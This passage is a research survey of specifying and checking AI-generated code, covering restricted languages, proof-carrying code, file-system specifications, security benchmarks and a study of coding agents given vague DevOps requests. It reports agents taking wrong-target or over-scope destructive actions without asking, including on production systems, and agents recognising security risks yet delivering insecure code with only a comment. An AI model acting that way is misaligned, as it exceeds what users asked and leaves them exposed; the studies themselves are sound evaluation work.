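Dwivedula and colleagues call these "execution-safety" properties, but only the first is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. The other two are liveness properties, since memory use that has grown for an hour may still level off. A monitor therefore could not enforce them directly, but Anvil's compiler can, because it checks a program before it runs. The check also doesn't depend on whether a function is meant for a cache or a scheduler.

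But Anvil also excludes many safe programs. A function that correctly checks every array index is memory-safe, but nobody can write it in Anvil.

### From generation to execution

One of Vulcan's heuristics is for computers with a small fast memory and a larger slow one. It decides which pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) to move into the fast memory.

1. **Template.** A developer writes 72 lines of code that supply three measurements: how often programs accessed each page in the last half second, and the bandwidth of each of the two memories.
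2. **Generation.** The model writes a scoring function in Anvil. It can also attach "listeners" to the measurements, which are ready-made components that keep averages, percentiles and other summaries of past values.
3. **Checking.** The Anvil compiler parses the function and rejects it if it contains a forbidden construct. This happens after the model has finished writing, whereas some other tools filter a model's output token by token.
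4. **Translation.** The compiler turns the function into C, which takes less than a second. Arithmetic and conditions carry over unchanged, and Anvil's built-in functions become calls to the C library.
5. **Linking.** An ordinary C compiler such as gcc produces machine code and connects it to the listeners.
6. **Scoring.** A test machine runs a memory benchmark called GUPS with the new heuristic, and the result guides the next attempt. The search began with a heuristic that moved no pages and continued for 100 rounds.
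7. **Execution.** Once a second, Vulcan's library uses the winning function to score and rank the pages, and the developer's code moves the highest-ranked ones into fast memory.

The winning function uses two moving averages of a page's access count. The fast average *f* follows recent counts closely, and the slow average *s* changes more gradually. It computes:

*a* = *f* / *s* if *s* > 0.001, and otherwise 1

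score = *f* × (1 + 0.55 × min(*a*, 2.5))

Suppose three pages all have *f* = 100. The page with *s* = 50 is getting busier and scores 210, while the pages with *s* = 100 and *s* = 200 score 155 and 127.5. The heuristic therefore ranks pages higher when their use is rising.

Anvil keeps no data between calls, so the function gets the averages by calling external functions, or externs, written in C or C++. The compiler has only each extern's name, argument types and return type, so an Anvil program is guaranteed to have the three properties only if every extern it calls has them too. People have to review the listeners, but only once, since many heuristics can share them. The listeners make up about 1,000 of the library's roughly 3,500 lines of C++.

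The Anvil compiler, another 3,500 lines, must also work correctly. Dwivedula and colleagues argue from the language's design that the three properties hold, but they do not report a machine-checked proof of the compiler. The properties do not cover every crash. The condition *s* > 0.001 prevents a division by zero, but the listed properties did not require the model to include it. Integer division by zero and signed integer overflow are both undefined in C.

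### Performance and overhead

Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on three kinds of task. One was scheduling jobs on "spot" machines, which cloud providers rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. The scheduler has to finish a job by its deadline while using spot machines as much as possible.

| Task | Compared with | Result for Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| spot machines, one region | a published hand-written scheduler | 4.9 times the savings |
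| spot machines, one region | unrestricted model search | 1.7 times the savings |
| spot machines, several regions | a multi-region version of the hand-written scheduler | better in 4 of 6 scenarios |
| spot machines, several regions | unrestricted model search | about 7% smaller savings |
| cache eviction, 32 settings | nine existing algorithms | best in 2 settings, in the top three in 13 |
| memory placement | ARMS, a hand-written system | 14.2% better on GUPS, equal on three other workloads |

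The one-region savings are relative to a simple scheduler that uses spot machines when it can and switches to reliable ones only when the deadline is close. Vulcan's heuristic saved $7.12 more per job than this scheduler, and the search for the heuristic cost $11. The factor of 4.9 is large partly because the hand-written scheduler did worse than the simple one in 52% of cases.

The cache results are weaker, since at least one existing algorithm did as well or better in 30 of the 32 settings. In the simulator, Vulcan's heuristics took on average 13.4 times as long to run as evicting the oldest object, compared with 1.0 times for LRU and 361 times for LRB, the slowest algorithm tested. Anvil adds no run-time overhead because its programs are translated into C, so the time is spent computing scores and updating the ranking. In one setting, scoring a sample of five objects cut the running time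 from 15 times the baseline to 5 times, with little effect on the miss rate.

These results suggest that the restrictions reduce performance only slightly. They may even have helped in the one-region task, where Dwivedula and colleagues suggest the smaller search space let the model find good rules sooner. In the several-region task, however, the restrictions prevent the scheduler from moving a job because one region looks especially attractive, since one function decides whether to move the job before another decides where.

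Vulcan still permits any bad decision that a short, terminating function can make. A scheduler that always waits has all three properties but never finishes a job. A loop that runs a billion times terminates, but far too late to be useful. Scoring heuristics on the test workload should eliminate these, but it cannot eliminate a heuristic that does well on the recorded workload and badly on later traffic.

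### Accepting any program with a proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, doesn't exclude safe programs merely because of the language constructs they use. The user chooses a safety policy, such as memory safety, and the producer sends a program with a proof that it satisfies the policy. A checker on the user's machine verifies the proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the producer or verify the compiler. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes compilers that produce both the program and the proof. If the policy is type safety, the proof can be as simple as type annotations in the compiled program, and the checker is a type checker.

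Restricting a language and requiring a proof are closely related ways to guarantee a property. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, which studies programs that generate other programs, describes a language in which every program includes a proof of the desired property. Conversely, if every program in a restricted language has a property, then showing that a program belongs to the language proves that it has the property. In Anvil, the compiler's check that a function is well-formed serves as the proof. The model doesn't have to write a proof, but it does have to write its code in Anvil.

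Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied Necula's idea to language models under the name "proof-carrying code completions". The user selects a policy, for instance that no file path may contain `..`, and can reuse it for every later request. Generated code can open or write files only through a fixed set of functions, each with preconditions that enforce the policy. The model writes its code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. If verification fails, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to five times.

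In the one case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a filename to the path `/home/user/documents/`. Its ordinary Python version joined the two without any check, so a user could supply `../../etc/passwd` and reach a file outside the directory. Its Dafny version passed verification on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

The Dafny version doesn't check the filename either. GPT-4 gave it preconditions that require the caller to supply a valid name without dangerous patterns. A caller written in verified Dafny has to prove that the name meets them, perhaps by testing it first, but nothing enforces the requirement on unverified callers. Preconditions that can't be met would let any function pass, so Kamran and colleagues checked that these could be. They also translated the policy into preconditions by hand. The study shows that the method can work on a small example, but it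 doesn't measure how often it would.

This general policy is useful because it applies to every program that opens files. But because it is so general, a function that always returns the same harmless path satisfies it, as does one that returns the right path. Kamran and colleagues had to read the Dafny code to decide whether it did what they had asked.

### How SysSpec describes a file system

A file system that behaved harmlessly but incorrectly would be useless, so Liu and colleagues wrote a specification for one, SpecFS, in a format called SysSpec. SpecFS keeps its data in memory and runs as an ordinary program outside the Linux kernel. Its design comes from AtomFS, an earlier file system with a formal correctness proof.

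SysSpec is structured English with types and some mathematics. For example, it states that after a write the file's size is max(*old size*, *offset* + *length*), instead of that the write "updates the size if necessary". A specification has up to four parts, which the function that creates a new file or directory, `atomfs_ins`, illustrates:

- **Contract.** The caller must supply a valid path and name. The function either adds the new entry and returns 0, or fails and returns −1.
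- **Invariant.** The root directory always exists, so the function does not need to check for it.
- **Module interface.** The function may rely on certain existing functions, such as `locate`, which follows a path to a directory. It guarantees a fixed signature to the modules that call it.
- **Locking rules.** A lock prevents other threads from changing a directory. `atomfs_ins` must hold no lock when it starts or ends. `locate` must start with a lock on its starting directory, and it returns holding only the lock on the directory it finds, or no lock if it finds none.

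The model can derive the locking steps from these rules. The function must lock the root directory before calling `locate`. If `locate` finds nothing, the function can return immediately, because it no longer holds a lock. Otherwise, before returning, it must release the lock on the directory that `locate` found.

Simple modules need only contracts and sometimes invariants. For harder ones, the developer adds a sentence or two about the intended approach, and for the hardest, a full algorithm.

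### Why `atomfs_rename` needed an algorithm

Liu and colleagues found two problems with describing only what a function must do. The first is that such a description doesn't constrain speed. A contract for sorting a list accepts both bubble sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, and quicksort, which is usually much faster. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSFoundry* that a contract for handing out free memory pages similarly accepts a single shared list. On a machine with many processors, each must wait its turn to use that list, so a developer who wants a separate list for each processor has to specify it.

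The second problem is that models may fail to find a correct program even if the contract describes one exactly. The example is `atomfs_rename`, which moves a file or directory and may have to lock several directories. Suppose one thread moves a file from directory A to directory B while another moves a file from B to A. If each locks its source directory and then waits for its destination, both wait forever. A contract about the state on return does not exclude this deadlock, because neither call returns. A single lock for the whole file system would prevent it but allow only one operation to run at a time.

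The specification therefore divides `atomfs_rename` into three phases. The function first follows the part of the path that the source and destination share, then the parts that differ, and finally makes its checks and moves the entry. The specification also defines the locking scheme for these phases.

At first, a single description covered both the file operations and the locking, and leading models consistently produced incorrect code from it. Liu and colleagues then moved the locking rules into a separate part of the specification. Their tools now prompt the model for a single-threaded version before prompting it to add the locks.

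Some of the detail in SysSpec excludes programs that meet the contract but are too slow, and some helps the model write a program that meets the contract at all. Better models will probably need less help, but the specification will still have to cover speed if the contract doesn't.

### What the tests showed

The design of SpecFS has 45 modules. Liu and colleagues counted a generated module as correct if it passed all the functional tests and a person judged it equivalent to a hand-written version. They then added the parts of the specification one after another, using DeepSeek-V3.1:

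| What the model received | Correct modules without locking (of 40) | Correct modules with locking (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| contracts, invariants and algorithms | 12 | 0 |
| the same, plus module interfaces | 40 | 0 |
| the same, plus locking rules | 40 | 4 |
| the same, plus automated review and testing | 40 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues print the first result as 40%, although 12 of 40 is 30%. Most of the early failures came from modules that did not fit together, so the interfaces made the largest difference. The table does not show how much the algorithms helped, because they were present from the first row. The researchers also added the parts in only one order, unlike experiments that compare several types of specification on the same tasks.

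With the full specification, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated all 45 modules correctly. Gemini generated 81.8% of them correctly when given an ordinary description and the correct code of the modules each one depended on. The complete file system is about 4,300 lines of C. It passed 690 of 754 tests from a standard suite, and Liu and colleagues attribute the 64 failures to unimplemented features.

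The specification had fewer lines than the generated C in every part of the system they compared, but this is not true of every function. The specification they print for a directory lookup in Linux is longer than the function the model wrote from it. That specification lists the comparisons in order and where to take and release each lock, so the model had few choices left.

In a trial with four students, SysSpec reduced the time to implement `atomfs_rename` from 13 hours to 2.4 hours. So not having to work out every line of the locking code may matter more than having a shorter specification.

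### What nobody has proved about SpecFS

The proof about AtomFS covers its hand-written code and does not apply to SpecFS. Liu and colleagues reused some of the formal conditions from AtomFS, but they check the generated code against them with a language model, whereas AtomFS used a proof checker. They argue that verifying code is easier than writing it and that two models are very unlikely to make matching mistakes. Both models are given the same specification, though, so an error in it could affect both. Liu and colleagues traced most of the problems in SpecFS to its specification.

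SpecFS can therefore still contain any bug that the tests and the reviewing model miss. Because it is written in C, these bugs can include the memory errors that Anvil excludes. Two threads may also interfere with each other when they run in an order that no test produced. The specification does not cover crash consistency, which concerns what data remains if the power fails halfway through a write.

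Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, extended the method to a complete operating system with about 8,000 lines of specification. The system boots and passes all 70 functional tests, but it too has no machine-checked proof.

Since 2024, other researchers have used models to produce such proofs, including for properties specific to one program. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code developed a correctness proof for part of a compiler with human guidance. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) combines models with a tool that searches all runs up to a certain length for violations, and applies them to systems code that has no contracts. In *P³* (2026), each accepted program comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

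*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) delegated the most work to models. Claude models wrote all of its code and proofs. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or proofs, because a proof assistant or a verified checker had to accept both.

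## Coding models when a security rule is unstated, hinted at or stated

The SpecFS researchers specified what each function had to do and, in some cases, which locks it had to hold. Someone who asks a coding agent for a booking site usually describes the pages and buttons but leaves out security. If they then publish the site without reading much of the code, a practice called vibe coding, the agent has made nearly every security decision alone.

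### Two hundred vibe-coded applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for vibe-coded applications by looking for traces of two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept a project only if AI had made its first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of all its commits, and had written at least 90% of its lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 were running on the public internet, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

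Two coding agents each audited every application twice, using two different sets of security instructions. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried a harmless attack on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed 1,186. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical.

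Broken access control, where users can reach data or functions that should be closed to them, was the largest group, with 339 cases. Injection, where a program treats a user's text as code or commands, accounted for 199, and faulty authentication for 176. Another 64 were logging failures, a category that combines logged secrets with forged or missing log entries.

Deng and colleagues read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each vulnerability had arisen.

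| Origin | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| hidden security rule | the code writes outside text into a web page without escaping it | 658 |
| demo-oriented design | access tokens sit in the browser, "encrypted" with Base64 | 174 |
| incomplete change | a new API-key check protects new routes but not 11 older ones | 110 |
| side effect of a fix | a login route with fixed credentials gets around an authentication error | 100 |
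| step left to the user | the user publishes database backups that the agent expected to stay private | 72 |
| forgotten obligation | the password check in a login route is still a "TODO" comment | 50 |
| hallucination | the code calls an encryption function that does not exist | 13 |
| insecure instruction | the project's own instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 |

In one of the nine cases in the last row, a file of standing instructions told the agent to disguise an OpenAI access key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, so that the key could safely go into the public code. The agent did so. The true number is probably higher than nine, because the researchers could recognise a case only if the instruction was still in the project.

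More than half the vulnerabilities broke an unstated rule. The researchers class these as "knowledge defects", but the finished code can't show that the model lacked the knowledge. An unescaped string looks the same whether or not the model could have explained why it needed escaping. The study also has no comparable set of applications written by people, so the 91% is not evidence that models do worse than human programmers.

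### Security-incomplete specifications

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give "hidden rule" an exact meaning in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, a hardware study in which models wrote register-transfer-level code. This code describes a chip's registers and how values move between them. Mistakes in it are expensive because nobody can patch the circuit after the factory has made it.

Let *w* be a known type of weakness, and let *O*<sub>w</sub> be the set of obligations that an implementation must meet to be free of it. A specification *s* is security-incomplete with respect to *w* if what it states fails to entail at least one of them:

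Incomplete(*s*, *w*) ⇔ ∃ *o* ∈ *O*<sub>w</sub> such that content(*s*) ⊭ *o*

A specification entails an obligation if every program that satisfies the specification also meets the obligation. If even one program satisfies the specification but breaks an obligation, the specification is incomplete. The login company's two conditions about logs and regions are security-incomplete with respect to weak password storage, because two of the six designs they allow use unsalted MD5.

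The definition depends on somebody's list of obligations. Yang and colleagues derive theirs from the guidance in the Common Weakness Enumeration and acknowledge that it is not exhaustive. A specification that misses an obligation on the list is therefore incomplete, but one that covers them all may still miss obligations that the list omits.

Their worked example is CWE-226, sensitive data left behind in something that will be reused. Imagine a module that encrypts data for several programs in turn. It loads a key into `key_reg` and a message into `plaintext_reg`, computes the ciphertext and raises a signal called `done`. To be free of the weakness, it must meet three obligations:

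1. It overwrites every register or buffer that held a secret before it finishes.
2. It does so after an error or an abort as well as after success.
3. Its outputs reveal nothing left over between the end of one job and the start of the next.

A specification that covers only encryption accepts all of these designs:

| Design | Correct ciphertext | Key remains after success | Key remains after an abort |
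|---|---|---|---|
| never clears its registers | yes | yes | yes |
| clears them when `done` rises | yes | no | yes |
| clears them however the job ends | yes | no | no |

Tests that compare ciphertexts cannot tell these designs apart.

The specification could add one sentence saying that the buffer must read as zero after completion. Yang and colleagues point out that this sentence entails the first obligation, although it doesn't mention security. It excludes the design that never clears anything, but it still allows the design that clears its registers only on success, because it doesn't cover aborts. A module could also comply by returning zeros whenever the buffer is read while keeping the key inside, where a debugging connection might reach it. A safer specification would require the module to overwrite both registers with zeros before it reports success, error or abort, and to reveal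 no part of their old contents in any output afterwards.

With the deleted `memset`, the programmer had at least asked for the overwrite. Here nobody has.

Hardware engineers often know these obligations but record them outside the functional description. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has 31 components with a machine-readable configuration file, and 28 of those files list security countermeasures, 283 in total. Yang and colleagues found none that appeared only in the functional description. A model given only that description may therefore not be given rules that the project has recorded.

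### Scores when nobody mentions security

The newest benchmark, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), tests current coding agents with instructions that describe only what the code should do. It uses 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly catalogued and 35 prepared by security experts from cases at their companies. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks, in which an agent has to write the missing function, the whole file, or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks.

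Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood an attack. The original vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests. The repaired code passes both, so an agent could too, and the instructions did not force it into the vulnerable design.

The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but much less of it was secure:

| Model | Works and is secure | The same, with a security reminder |
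|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | not tested |

In one task, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports an archive of settings in YAML, a common text format. The instructions said to parse each entry as YAML but didn't specify a method. Kimi K3 used a Java library's default parser, which attackers can exploit because it lets an uploaded file determine which Java objects the program creates. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted parser and passed every test.

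The results depended heavily on the type of weakness. The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts passed both sets of tests. They did worst on information exposure (revealing data that should stay private), where only one of 144 attempts passed. Three of 126 passed for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the source of the missing rule. A check that an array index is in bounds is part of the code being written, and a careful programmer adds it without being asked. But a policy on which data a response may reveal, or which addresses a server may contact, can't be found in the code alone. That seems right, and the company's rule about keeping data in Europe is a clear example. A model could not work out from a request for a login service that Virginia was forbidden,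 however well it understood databases.

Wu and colleagues chose the public cases partly for difficulty, favouring large projects and complicated repairs, and every task is built around a known opportunity to make a mistake. The scores therefore do not estimate how often everyday generated code is vulnerable. Comparing the rate of working code with the rate of secure code is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

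### What a hint can do

The reminder in the table was a one-sentence instruction to write code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. Although it named no particular weakness, it raised the joint score of three models by 15 to 22 percentage points, while the proportion of working code hardly changed. These models could evidently supply much of the missing security when prompted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point, so the reminder helps some models little. Even for the three that improved, scores for information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom.

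Deng and colleagues tested more hints in a controlled experiment. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again. Then they checked the new code by hand for the same vulnerability or a similar one. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt in the style of a non-expert, and seven variations each changed one thing. The agent attempted each of the 70 tasks three times in all eight settings, for a total of 1,680 runs.

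The vulnerability returned in 434 runs. The last two columns of the table below show only the vulnerabilities that came from hidden rules (22 of the 70) and from insecure instructions (4 of the 70).

| Setting | All vulnerabilities | Hidden rules | Insecure instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 54 of 210 (25.7%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11.0%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
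| agent receives security-hardening guidance | 25 of 210 (11.9%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 0 of 12 |
| prompt adds "write well-structured code" | 48 of 210 (22.9%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 12 (41.7%) |
| prompt adds "review your changes" | 50 of 210 (23.8%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
| prompt has detailed technical instructions | 96 of 210 (45.7%) | 24 of 66 (36.4%) | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |
| weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 of 210 (39.5%) | 27 of 66 (40.9%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
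| stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 of 210 (26.2%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) |

Adding the phrase "ready for production" to the prompt cut failures on hidden rules from 16 runs to 4. The phrase contains no information about escaping text or checking permissions, so in most of those cases the model must already have had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it until the prompt implied that real people would use the result. Calling these failures "knowledge defects" is therefore misleading for this model. Asking the agent to review its changes had no effect on failures on hidden rules, and neither did using the stronger model.

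The same phrase seemed to make insecure instructions more dangerous, raising failures from one run in twelve (8.3%) to three (25.0%). Deng and colleagues suggest that the phrase brings out omitted requirements but doesn't override an explicit request for something unsafe. This is plausible, but the difference is only two runs, and the test covered only four vulnerabilities. The other three added prompts produced between three and seven failures out of twelve, so the baseline may have had only one failure by luck.

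The detailed prompt did worst of all the settings. According to Deng and colleagues, its technical instructions led the agent to follow the request more literally and use less judgement about security. None of the prompts disclosed the security criterion. A longer specification can be less safe than a short one if the added detail isn't about security, and people who copy in technical instructions they don't fully understand take this risk without noticing.

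In 123 of the 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a setting, the vulnerability came back in some of the three runs but not in others, so one secure answer is weak evidence that a prompt works.

### Naming the weakness and spelling out the obligation

A prompt can also name the type of weakness, which gives the model more than a hint but less than a full rule. Yang and colleagues compared several levels of help in their benchmark, SecRTL-Gen. It contains 98 hardware designs, mostly small parts of real open-source chips, each in four languages. Five models wrote every design five times, and separate tests measured function and security. At the lowest level, the model received only the functional specification. At the next, it also had to write its own security analysis before the code. At the third, it received the name and short description of the relevant weakness, for example "Sensitive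 Information in Resource Not Removed Before Reuse".

That description still leaves the model to work out which registers to clear and when. Yang and colleagues therefore built a system, RTL-Obliger, that finds the concrete obligations:

1. A model lists the design's registers and operations in a small fixed vocabulary, marking for instance that `key_reg` holds a secret and that other jobs will reuse it.
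2. An ordinary program compares this list with patterns of known weaknesses. If a reusable secret register is written but never cleared, the program reports the gap and names the register.
3. A model discards obligations that do not apply to this design.
4. A model writes a working draft from the functional specification alone, then revises it to meet the obligations.

The published averages imply the following split:

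| What the model received | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure but does not work | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| functional specification | 19.0% | 57.3% | 4.3% | 19.4% |
| the same, and an instruction to analyse security | 45.6% | 17.8% | 8.6% | 28.0% |
| the same specification, and the named weakness | 50.2% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 30.7% |
| obligations from RTL-Obliger, in two stages | 61.6% | 10.3% | 7.9% | 20.2% |

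Naming the weakness reduced the share of designs that worked but were insecure from more than half to about a tenth. The security pass rate rose from 23.3% to 59.4%, but the functional pass rate fell from 76.3% to 60.1%, and most of that loss appears in the last column. A design that does not compile counts as failing both kinds of test, so some of these models may have written broken code while trying to add protection.

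With concrete obligations, the functional pass rate recovered to 71.9% and security reached 69.5%. These results reflect two changes, because RTL-Obliger also separates the draft from the revision. Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The full system produced designs that passed everything in 57.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% without the separate draft and 49.7% when a model, rather than the pattern-matching program, proposed the obligations. Each reduced system was run only once, but the comparisons suggest that finding the right concrete obligation helped more than separating the draft from the revision.

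More functional testing would not have closed the gap. Yang and colleagues also tried MAGE, a system of several agents that write tests and repair code that fails them. With the same DeepSeek model, its designs worked 71.9% of the time but were secure only 14.0% of the time. Adding an agent that wrote security tests raised the security rate to 30.6%, well below what RTL-Obliger achieved with far less computation.

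### Rules that belong to one application

A catalogue of weaknesses can supply rules that many programs share, but not rules specific to one application, such as that a tennis club manager may edit only the courts that manager runs. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, tested how much such specific rules add. An agent using GPT-5.3-Codex built the server for a tennis-court booking service from a detailed functional specification. In one condition it received only that specification. In another it also received the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a general list of security requirements from the non-profit OWASP. In the last, a security model written for this application replaced the ASVS.

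The researchers call this model "multilayered" because it connects each part of the system to a threat, each threat to a requirement, and each requirement to rules for the code and tests. Its requirements are more specific than a general standard's. For example, instead of "prevent unauthorised access", it would state that a regular user must not read, change or delete something another user owns, unless an administrator role or explicit permission allows it.

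The researchers ran each condition three times and applied 221 hidden tests to every result. The table shows the most common number of failures in each condition.

| Tests | No security rules | General standard | Application's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| business logic (43 tests) | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| protection of administrator accounts (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| input validation (38) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| authorisation (30) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
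| conformance to the specified interface (34) | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| all tests (221) | 50 | 42 | 36 |

The application's own rules helped most with requirements that a general standard barely covers, such as preventing the last administrator from being demoted. The general standard worked just as well for input validation, which is relevant to more applications.

Results within each condition differed by at most two failures, so the improvement for this model and service is unlikely to be due to chance. But only one model and one service were tested. The best version still failed 36 tests, and the failure total includes ordinary defects as well as security failures.

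Someone also has to write the application's rules. Grynets and colleagues tried to automate part of this work for a different system, which isolates web browsers. They gave a model a description of the system and compared the threats it listed with an existing list of 11. The model covered five fully and six partly. Its list is useful as a draft, but an expert still needs to correct it.

### Why a stated rule can still fail

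A security failure can mean that the model never learned the rule, learned it but failed to apply it, or applied it and broke something else. Stating the rule can help in the first case, but repeating a rule the model has already learned may achieve little. If the model breaks the program while adding protection, it needs functional tests and perhaps a separate revision step.

Reruns of vibe-coded tasks provide direct evidence that models sometimes fail to apply what they know about security. Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. The other 344 runs may include cases where the model knew the risk and did not mention it. Deng and colleagues recommend that the software around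 the agent prevent it from completing a task while a recognised risk remains unresolved. This seems better than relying on users to act on comments in code they aren't reading.

RTL-Obliger's failures support the same conclusion. It produced 9,800 designs, of which 3,765 failed at least one set of tests. In 799 of these failures, the program had not found the relevant weakness, so the model never received the rule it needed. In 2,755, the model had received obligations and the code still failed. Some of those 2,755 designs were secure and failed only the functional tests, so the total includes both designs that applied the rules badly and designs in which applying the rules compromised the intended function.

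The tennis service is a milder example of the conflict. It failed 14 tests of the specified interface with its own security rules and 13 without them. Grynets and colleagues explain that a server can correctly refuse a dangerous request but send the refusal in the wrong format. This problem is real, but a difference of one test is too small to show that the security rules caused more interface failures.

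Writing all the rules into the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them either. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models about 20 rules for each of five kinds of work, including writing code. Roughly half the rules set safety limits, and the rest described features of a helpful answer, such as its content or format. Two thirds of the 1,500 requests invited the model to break a safety rule, often in a disguised way.

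A response that broke any safety rule scored 0. A safe response scored 0.3 + 0.7*r*, where *r* is the share of the applicable helpfulness rules it followed. A safe response that followed half of them scored 0.65. A refusal that followed none scored 0.3, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

Most of the 33 models scored below 65%. The best, GPT-5-chat, reached 82.14%, and GPT-4.1 came next with 69.20%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and most of the tasks did not involve code, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current coding agents follow stated rules. The effect of checking is more useful here. Zhang and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, work on the helpfulness rules, then the safety rules, and finally audit its answer against both. Its score rose from 51.03% to 62.92%. The rules were in the prompt from the start, so the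 gain came from applying them.

### When only the user knows the answer

A model may have learned from other programs that passwords need a slow hash, but training can't tell it which of four old branches a particular user wants to delete. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of missing information about what the user wants. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers 69 families of DevOps tasks, such as deleting branches, rolling back releases and changing access to running services. A wrong guess in these tasks can do damage before anyone has a chance to review code.

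For each family, Ji and colleagues kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the wording in three ways:

- **Clarity of intent**, in four levels, from a fully stated action to one the agent must infer.
- **Certainty of target**, in four levels, from the full name of one object to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- **Blast radius**, in two levels, from a contained setting to a shared or production system where a mistake affects other people.

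This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The researchers ran the prompts with five combinations of a model and an agent program, in isolated containers and with no human approving each action. They compared the state of the system before and after each run. An agent could make two kinds of error in the same run. It hit the wrong target if it acted on an object other than the intended one, and went over scope if it did something broader or more destructive than necessary.

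| Agent program and model | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Over scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

These percentages are of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both correct and harmful runs because it acted far more often than the others.

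The clarity of the target had the largest effect. Among runs in which an agent acted, the share of correct actions fell from 67.9% with the clearest target to 8.6% with the vaguest, and wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, reducing correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted about as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% in the contained setting.

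Performance collapses with vague targets partly because of how the test is designed. If a phrase fits several objects and the scoring accepts only one, an agent that guesses will usually be wrong, however capable it is. The agents would have done better to ask. The models are also small or fairly old, so current ones may behave differently. The agents' failure to account for damage is harder to excuse, since the prompts contained cues about the setting.

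Stating a general rule, such as "never touch production data", would prevent some of these actions, but it would not identify the branch. For that, the user can name the object or the agent can ask which one is meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of its runs with OpenCode and 44.5% with Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The program around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with Codex but only 10.5% with OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask the user a question.

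## How much structure to specify: Skeleton Coding and related experiments

If a user tells a coding agent only what a program should do, the agent decides how to organise it, including which modules and data types to use and what each function does. In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) argue that this can greatly increase the user's work, because the number of tests needed to specify a program depends on how the agent organises it.

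Their example is NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers. Its rules for selecting part of an array have many edge cases, and a user would need many tests to cover them all. Most of these cases follow from one design decision, to treat an array as a view of a block of memory with a fixed step between elements. Examples of inputs and outputs can't express this decision, but an agent that makes it gets most of the cases right together, instead of handling each one separately and risking a mistake in any of them.

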